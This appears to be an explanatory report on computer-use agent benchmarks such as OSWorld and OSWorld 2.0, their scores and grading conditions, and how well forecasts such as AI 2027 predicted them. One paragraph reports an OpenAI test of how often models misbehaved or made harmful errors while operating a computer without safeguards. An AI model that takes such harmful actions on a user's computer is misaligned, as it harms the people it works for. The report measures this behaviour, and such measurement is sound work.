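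Scores also fall when similar tasks are graded more strictly. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) divided more than 300 tasks into over 2,800 subgoals and used language models to judge whether an agent met each one. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7% under this method, compared with 83.4% on OSWorld. Common errors included misplaced clicks and actions unrelated to the current subgoal. Some of the difference could also come from agents that reached the right result in a way the subgoals did not cover.

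### Small models

Models small enough to run on a single good graphics card passed CUA within eight months of the Operator launch. DeepMiner-Mano-7B, which has about 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), scored 40.1% at 100 steps in September 2025. In January 2026, Meituan's EvoCUA-8B scored 46.1% at 50 steps, compared with CUA's 31.3% at the same limit. Neither model needed a separate channel for code.

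Holo3-35B-A3B, the model that scored 80.4% in April 2026, has about 35 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token. H Company trained it specifically for computer use. So about a year after CUA set its record, a high score on OSWorld's short tasks no longer indicated an especially large or general model.

### Tasks on websites

Far fewer later scores are available for the launch's web benchmarks. Google reported 88.9% on WebVoyager for its Gemini 2.5 computer-use model, 1.9 points above CUA's 87.0%, but the two companies did not test on identical tasks. WebVoyager had little room left for improvement by then, at least as developers measured it.

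OpenAI's results tables for GPT-6 Astra do not include WebArena, WebVoyager or Online-Mind2Web. OpenAI uses a benchmark it calls Mind2Web, but only to measure speed, not how many tasks the model completes. With an updated version of Codex, GPT-6 Astra completed tasks 1.9 times as fast as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did in the existing product.

A newer test suggests that live websites remain difficult. Browser Use's *Claude Fable Sets High Score on BU Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 completed 80.0% of 100 tasks, 12 points more than GPT-5.5. The tasks involve forms, downloaded files and pages that change as the agent works. Browser Use wrote both the benchmark and the software that ran the models. The 80.0% cannot be compared with CUA's 87.0% on WebVoyager because the tasks differ. The run cost $580.87, or almost $6 per task, while the *Fara-7B* team paid 91 cents per WebVoyager task for CUA.

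### OSWorld 2.0

XLANG Lab released OSWorld 2.0 in June 2026, when leading models had little room left to improve on the original benchmark. *OSWorld2.0* (2026) describes 108 workflows that take a person a median of about 1.6 hours, roughly 50 times the median for the original tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 tool calls per task, compared with about 30 on the original benchmark.

In one task, the agent helps a user with a reimbursement claim in an expense system. In another, it fills in an application related to a student visa. The agent may need facts from several documents, or information that arrives while it is working. According to Snorkel AI (2026), which helped fund the benchmark, the tasks use professional desktop programs and 31 websites that the testers host themselves.

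According to Epoch AI, tasks have about 27 checkpoints on average, some weighted more than others. The strict score is the share of tasks on which an agent passes every checkpoint, while the partial score is the average share of checkpoints it passes. An agent that passed 26 of 27 equally weighted checkpoints on every task would have a partial score of 96% and a strict score of zero. The strict score is therefore more comparable to the success rates OpenAI reported in 2025.

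At the June release, Claude Opus 4.8 had the best strict score, 20.6%, and a partial score of 54.8%. From these two numbers one can work out how far it got on the tasks it did not finish:

(partial − strict) / (1 − strict) = (0.548 − 0.206) / (1 − 0.206) = 0.43

It passed about 43% of the checkpoints on those tasks. The agents rarely failed because they could not operate the programs. More often they forgot a constraint, overlooked new information, guessed when they should have asked the user, or did not check their work.

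OSWorld 2.0 reports that several models that had scored close to or above the human baseline on OSWorld-Verified did very badly on its longer tasks. The OSWorld 2.0 scores below come from Steel.dev.

| Model | OSWorld-Verified | OSWorld 2.0, partial | OSWorld 2.0, strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.1% | 41.5% | 8.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 73.1% | 22.1% | 4.6% |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 73.3% | 21.5% | 2.8% |
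| MiniMax M3 | 75.2% | 22.3% | 4.6% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest score of the four on OSWorld-Verified and the highest on OSWorld 2.0. Success on two-minute tasks was evidently a poor predictor of success on tasks that take an hour or more.

The step limit still has a large effect, as it did for CUA. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.7 partial scores of 20.3% with 150 steps, 39.8% with 300 and 49.1% with 500. GPT-5.5 rose only from 46.7% to 49.5% between 150 and 300 steps and then stopped improving. But GPT-5.5 could send several actions in one batch, while Claude Opus 4.7 used standard calls in those runs, so GPT-5.5 could do more within the same step limit.

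### Scores since June 2026

Developers soon reported much higher scores, but under different conditions. XLANG Lab changed some tasks and grading in an August version of the benchmark, and some companies tested only the tasks that work without internet access. Except where noted in the table, each company tested its own model.

| Agent | Partial | Strict | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.8% | 20.6% | Run by the benchmark's authors |
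| Claude Opus 5 | 70.6% | – | Average of five runs |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 31.4% | Run by Snorkel AI |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 66.9% | 32.0% | Meta's own harness |
| Simular Sai | 73.0% | 28.3% | Agent system from a co-author of the benchmark |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | 41.7% | Modified tasks and grading |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | – | Offline subset |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 69.2% | – | Offline subset, best of three runs |

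Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest scores in both columns, but OpenAI and Steel.dev both note that Anthropic modified the tasks and grading for this run. Neither explains what changed, so it is unclear how much of the jump to 41.7% came from the model. The best strict score among the other runs is Meta's 32.0%. Snorkel AI's test of Claude Opus 5 gave a similar score of 31.4%. Snorkel AI did not develop the model, though it did help create the benchmark. Together, these two results are better evidence of progress since June than the 41.7%.

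GPT-6 Astra's 72.6% can't be compared with the nearly identical human baseline on the original OSWorld, because it is an average of checkpoints on long tasks, while the baseline is the share of short tasks that students completed. The benchmark's creators measured Claude Opus 5 at 70.2% on the same offline subset, so GPT-6 Astra led by 2.4 points on at most 108 tasks, too little to establish which model was better. Google reported its best run, which gives Gemini 4 Argon a small advantage over models whose developers reported an average.

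GPT-6 Astra's clearer gain was in speed. OpenAI estimated that it took about 40 minutes per task, compared with about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 65.7%. A person takes a median of about 96 minutes, but that is the time to finish a task, whereas GPT-6 Astra left some checkpoints unmet.

OpenAI also compared how often models misbehaved while using a computer. It selected tasks likely to provoke mistakes and ran every model without the usual product safeguards. GPT-6 Astra's rate was 2.4%, compared with 22.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.5% for Claude Fable 5.1. These rates are not comparable with the 13 harmful errors OpenAI counted in 100 ordinary tasks before the Operator launch, because the newer tasks were deliberately difficult.

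As of late November 2026, Steel.dev listed no OSWorld 2.0 score for the newer Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. Other tests of professional work give some idea of their ability. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on Agents' Last Exam and cost less than a third as much to run. GPT-6.2 Astra also scored 5.5 points higher than Claude Fable 5.2, whose result excluded nine tasks that used a fallback model. On AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 51.4% and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 53.9%, according to Anthropic's results as reported in Vonk's *Claude Fable 5.2 is out* (2026).

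## How well did forecasts of computer use match what happened?

Forecasts of OSWorld scores for 2025 came fairly close. A survey that closed three days before the Operator launch had a median forecast of 60% for the end of the year, and its organisers eventually recorded an outcome of 72.6%. *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025, forecast 65% by the end of August. Agents reached that level between five weeks and about six months late, depending on how one adjusts for fixes to the benchmark. The survey's respondents predicted revenue and public opinion less accurately than most test scores.

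### The AI Digest survey

AI Digest, which publishes explainers about AI, ran the survey with researchers from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Respondents predicted, among other things, the best OSWorld score by 31 December 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that the survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and had 421 respondents after filtering.

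The survey listed a best score of 24.5%, from OSCAR, an agent that ran on GPT-4o and saw the screen with its buttons and fields labelled. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which used plain screenshots, had 22.0%. Respondents therefore answered without knowing CUA's 38.1%. That result alone covered 38% of the rise that the median respondent expected over the whole year, from 24.5% to 60%. By April, scores had risen about halfway to the median forecast.

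AI Digest recruited the respondents mainly through X and its own newsletter, so they were not a cross-section of experts. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Only 352 answered the OSWorld question. Epoch AI analysed the results with the survey's organisers and read the reasons that some respondents gave. Those with high forecasts tended to see OSWorld as an engineering problem that time and effort would solve, while those with low forecasts thought it needed visual skills that language models lacked. Epoch AI considers the argument about visual skills overstated because an agent can do much of OSWorld without the graphical interface, though few people probably knew this at the time.

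Some respondents also gave a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome. Of 127 valid ranges, 85.8% contained it, so these respondents were slightly underconfident as a group. Epoch AI seems to have calculated this share before the recorded outcome changed.

### Which score counts as the outcome

Epoch AI first reported the outcome as 66.3%, which made the median forecast about 6 points too low. It later changed the figure to 72.6%, which raised the error to about 12 points. The higher score is Agent S3's best-of-ten result, which Simular (2025) announced on 16 December, two weeks before the deadline.

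*Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each make five attempts at a task. For every action, Opus compares the screen before and after and writes down what changed. GPT-5 then compares the ten accounts and picks the attempt it judges best. The method helps because attempts often fail on different tasks, so a good judge can find a success where a single attempt would have failed.

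The size of the forecasting error depends heavily on whether such a system counts.

| What counts | Score on OSWorld-Verified | Error of the 60% forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone, one attempt | 62.9% | 2.9 points too low |
| Agent S3 with GPT-5, average single attempt | 62.6% | 2.6 points too low |
| Agent S3 with GPT-5, best of ten | 69.9% | 9.9 points too low |
| Agent S3 with GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, best of ten | 72.6% | 12.6 points too low |

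The survey's rules appear in Manifold's *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025?*, a play-money prediction market on the same question. The rules allowed any method that didn't give the AI an unfair advantage over the human testers. They ruled out pass@k, in which the benchmark's grader picks the best of several attempts, because the testers, who were students, had one attempt and no access to the grader.

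Agent S3 makes ten complete attempts at a task, and GPT-5 picks the winner without seeing the grader's verdict. One trader wrongly argued that Agent S3 was acceptable because its attempts shared a plan and only one ran to the end. GPT-5's not seeing the verdict is a better defence, but the students could not do a task ten times on ten fresh machines and hand in the best result.

Under the rules, an AI system also could not spend more on computing than a person would earn for doing the same task. At an illustrative wage of $30 an hour, a student would earn 93 cents in the median time of 112 seconds. Agent S3 with GPT-5 makes about 35 model calls per attempt, or about 350 in ten attempts, so each call could cost no more than about a quarter of a cent to stay within that limit. The *Fara-7B* team paid an average of about 2.4 cents per action for CUA. Prices differ between models, but the winning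 system may well have broken this rule on short tasks.

It was also unclear which version of OSWorld should count. Lifland, one of the survey's organisers, wrote on Manifold that the answer should be based on the original benchmark, or on a best guess at what the score on it would have been. By the end of the year, the leading results were on OSWorld-Verified, and the organisers accepted one of those. The market closed in January 2026 with 70–80% as the winning range.

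### Forecasts made after the launch

The forecasting site Metaculus, which combines its users' predictions, also hosted the question, under the title *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025?* (2024). The median was 70.8% from 10 forecasters in February 2025 and 72.3% from 11 in June. The middle half of the combined June forecast ran from 62.9% to 82.3%.

The June median was within half a point of the recorded outcome, but this is weak evidence of skill. It came from only eleven people, who had already seen CUA's score and several months of further progress. The close match also depends on counting the best-of-ten system. If the question had covered only single models and resolved to Claude Sonnet 4.5's 62.9%, the Metaculus forecast would have been more than 9 points too high, and the earlier survey would have been closer.

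### AI 2027 and its critics

On 3 April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed story of how AI might develop over the next few years, with numerical forecasts in the footnotes. *AI 2027* forecasts that agents will score 65% on OSWorld in mid-2025, compared with 38% for Operator and 70% for a typical skilled person who is not an expert. In a later footnote, it forecasts that the leading company's public agent will score 80% in early 2026. That footnote also gives 80%, rather than the earlier 70%, as the level of a skilled non-expert.

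By mid-July, the best score on the original benchmark was 45.2%. *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* (2025), a forum post, noted that this was only 7 points above Operator's score and almost 20 below the forecast. It suggested that the scenario's early milestones might take twice as long as forecast. If everything else were delayed at the same rate, the self-improving AI that the scenario places in 2027 would arrive in 2029.

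One of the scenario's authors mostly agreed in the comments, but explained that "mid 2025" meant the end of August and admitted that the text had never made this clear. In August, a framework called CoAct-1, which combined CUA with OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, reached about 60%, apparently on the repaired benchmark. The shortfall at the end of August was therefore closer to 5 points than 20, at least before adjusting for the repair.

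In October, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) argued that the forecast had come true only weeks late. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had reached about 62% at the end of September, and Agent S3 had reached 70% on 3 October. A reader objected that these scores were on OSWorld-Verified, while the forecast was about the original OSWorld. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had scored about 8 points higher on OSWorld-Verified than on the original, so later agents' scores might also be higher than they would have been on the original.

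The post's author replied that Operator's score had fallen from 38% to 31% and that humans scored about 70% on both versions. Neither point is strong, because there are doubts about XLANG Lab's harness for CUA and the human baseline predates the repair. The objection is better supported, although it is also based largely on one model.

If the benchmark's repair raised later agents' scores as much as it raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, a score of 65% on the original OSWorld would correspond to roughly 73% to 75% on OSWorld-Verified. Agents reached that range between December 2025 and February 2026, about four to six months after the forecast's deadline.

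The AI Futures Project graded its own predictions in February 2026. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* estimates that progress on measurable quantities ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace up to the end of 2025. (The match with the 65% OSWorld forecast is a coincidence.) That estimate gives each category of prediction equal weight. Weighting each prediction equally instead gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but nearly half of the predictions are about computing power. The post discusses the scenario's miss on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, but does not assess the OSWorld forecast separately.

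The pace of progress on OSWorld can be estimated in the same way. In the scenario, agents had 150 days, from 3 April to 31 August, to reach 65%. Agent S3 passed that score on OSWorld-Verified after 183 days, or 82% of the scenario's pace (150 / 183). If the equivalent target was about 73%, Agent S3 nearly reached it after 257 days, or 58% of the scenario's pace. The AI Futures Project's overall estimate is between these two percentages.

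The forecast of 80% for early 2026 was more accurate. Holo3 scored 80.4% on OSWorld-Verified in April 2026, which meets the forecast if "early 2026" includes April. However, the same doubt about the benchmark applies, and the scenario was about a leading company's general agent, not a small specialist like Holo3.

*AI 2027* also set out a faster timeline than its authors' median expectation, though it was close to the timing most of them thought most likely, according to a comment by one of them on *Checking in on AI-2027*. Another commenter noted that even a committed sceptic of the scenario would probably not have been much further off over so short a period. The OSWorld forecast is therefore a poor test of what the scenario predicts for 2027.

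### Two simple extrapolations

Could someone have done as well by extending a trend? The two calculations below are illustrations made with hindsight, not published forecasts.

On the original OSWorld, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 22.0% in October 2024 and CUA scored 38.1% in January 2025, a difference of 16.1 points in three months. If scores kept rising at that rate, they would reach 102.5% after another year. A straight-line projection fails because a success rate cannot exceed 100%, and progress measured in points has to slow down as scores approach that limit.

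Odds avoid this problem. The odds of success are the success rate divided by the failure rate:

odds = p / (1 − p)

A success rate of 50% means odds of 1 to 1, and 80% means odds of 4 to 1. The odds can keep doubling without the success rate ever reaching 100%. Going from 50% to 67% doubles the odds, and so does going from 90% to about 95%.

Between October and January, the odds of success rose 2.18-fold, from 0.282 to 0.616. Four more rises of that size would bring the odds to 14.0, a success rate of 93%, in January 2026. That is about 20 percentage points above even the best-of-ten result, which came from the newer version of the benchmark.

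Part of the error comes from the unequal step limits. CUA scored 32.6% with a 50-step limit, the same as Claude's. Using that score, the odds rose only 1.71-fold, and the same calculation gives 81%, which is still too high. The larger problem is that two scores from two companies, one of them a new record, are too few to establish a trend. A record is likely to come just after an unusually large jump, so extrapolating from it tends to overestimate later progress.

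The second calculation uses only official OSWorld-Verified scores at 100 steps, dated by the release of each model.

| Model | Release | Success rate | Odds | Rise in odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUA | January 2025 | 30.5% | 0.44 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 62.9% | 1.70 | 3.9-fold |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 86.0% | 6.14 | 3.6-fold |

The two periods are each about eight months long. Progress seems to have slowed when measured in points, from a gain of 32.4 in the first period to 23.1 in the second, but it was almost steady when measured in odds.

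This comparison is weak evidence because the three models were chosen after the results were known, and three points give only two growth rates. The first rate also depends on CUA's disputed score. If XLANG Lab's software lowered CUA's score by 7.6 points, the first rise was 2.8-fold, and progress sped up. The first period also shrinks to less than seven months if it starts in March 2025, when OpenAI began selling the version that XLANG Lab tested.

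The formula also assumes that a perfect agent would score 100%, but some of the faulty tasks that Epoch AI found may be impossible to pass except by luck. If the true ceiling is 95%, replacing 1 with 0.95 in the formula changes the two rises to 4.1-fold and 4.9-fold, which turns a slight slowdown into an acceleration. Extrapolations depend more on the assumed ceiling as scores get closer to it.

### What the scores say about wider progress

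The AI Digest survey also covered four other benchmarks and some real-world effects of AI, so it offers a limited test of whether people who can forecast scores can forecast anything else. These are the median forecasts for the end of 2025 and the outcomes Epoch AI gives.

| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 60% | 72.6% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
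| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% |

Epoch AI concludes that the forecasters were mostly right about benchmarks and had mixed results on real-world effects. They forecast about half the revenue the companies reached and more than three times the actual level of public concern. Part of the revenue error came from the survey, which gave an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. With the correct figure of about $6.4 billion, a respondent who expected revenue to triple would have forecast $19.2 billion, which is still far too low.

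The contrast is less clear than it looks. The Cybench forecast missed by 20 points, and test scores cannot exceed 100%, which limits how far off a forecast can be, whereas revenue has no such limit. The median survey respondent also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its own rating of its models' biological and chemical risk to "high", which Epoch AI counts as having happened. But Binksmith and colleagues had said in May that the question could not be settled because OpenAI had replaced its rating system, so this miss is weak evidence about the forecasters' accuracy.

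Respondents who expected machines to outdo human workers at everything by 2030 predicted the benchmark scores about as accurately as those who expected it later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference was well within chance, so the results do not show whose longer-term view was better. People with opposite views about the coming decade can agree on next year's scores because some of them doubt that the scores measure progress towards such machines.

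According to Epoch AI, models that do well on OSWorld tend to do well on the survey's other benchmarks too, perhaps because all of them partly reflect the same general ability. A rising OSWorld score is therefore some evidence that models are improving at more than computer use, but much weaker evidence that people will let models operate their computers.

*AI 2027* forecast a score of 65%, but also expected agents that order food or sum up a budget to improve on Operator and still "struggle to get widespread usage". The AI Futures Project judges this second prediction correct for ChatGPT agent, Operator's successor. Demand for coding agents was much stronger. By September 2025, Anthropic's Claude Code had annualized revenue of more than $500 million, and its usage had grown more than tenfold in three months.
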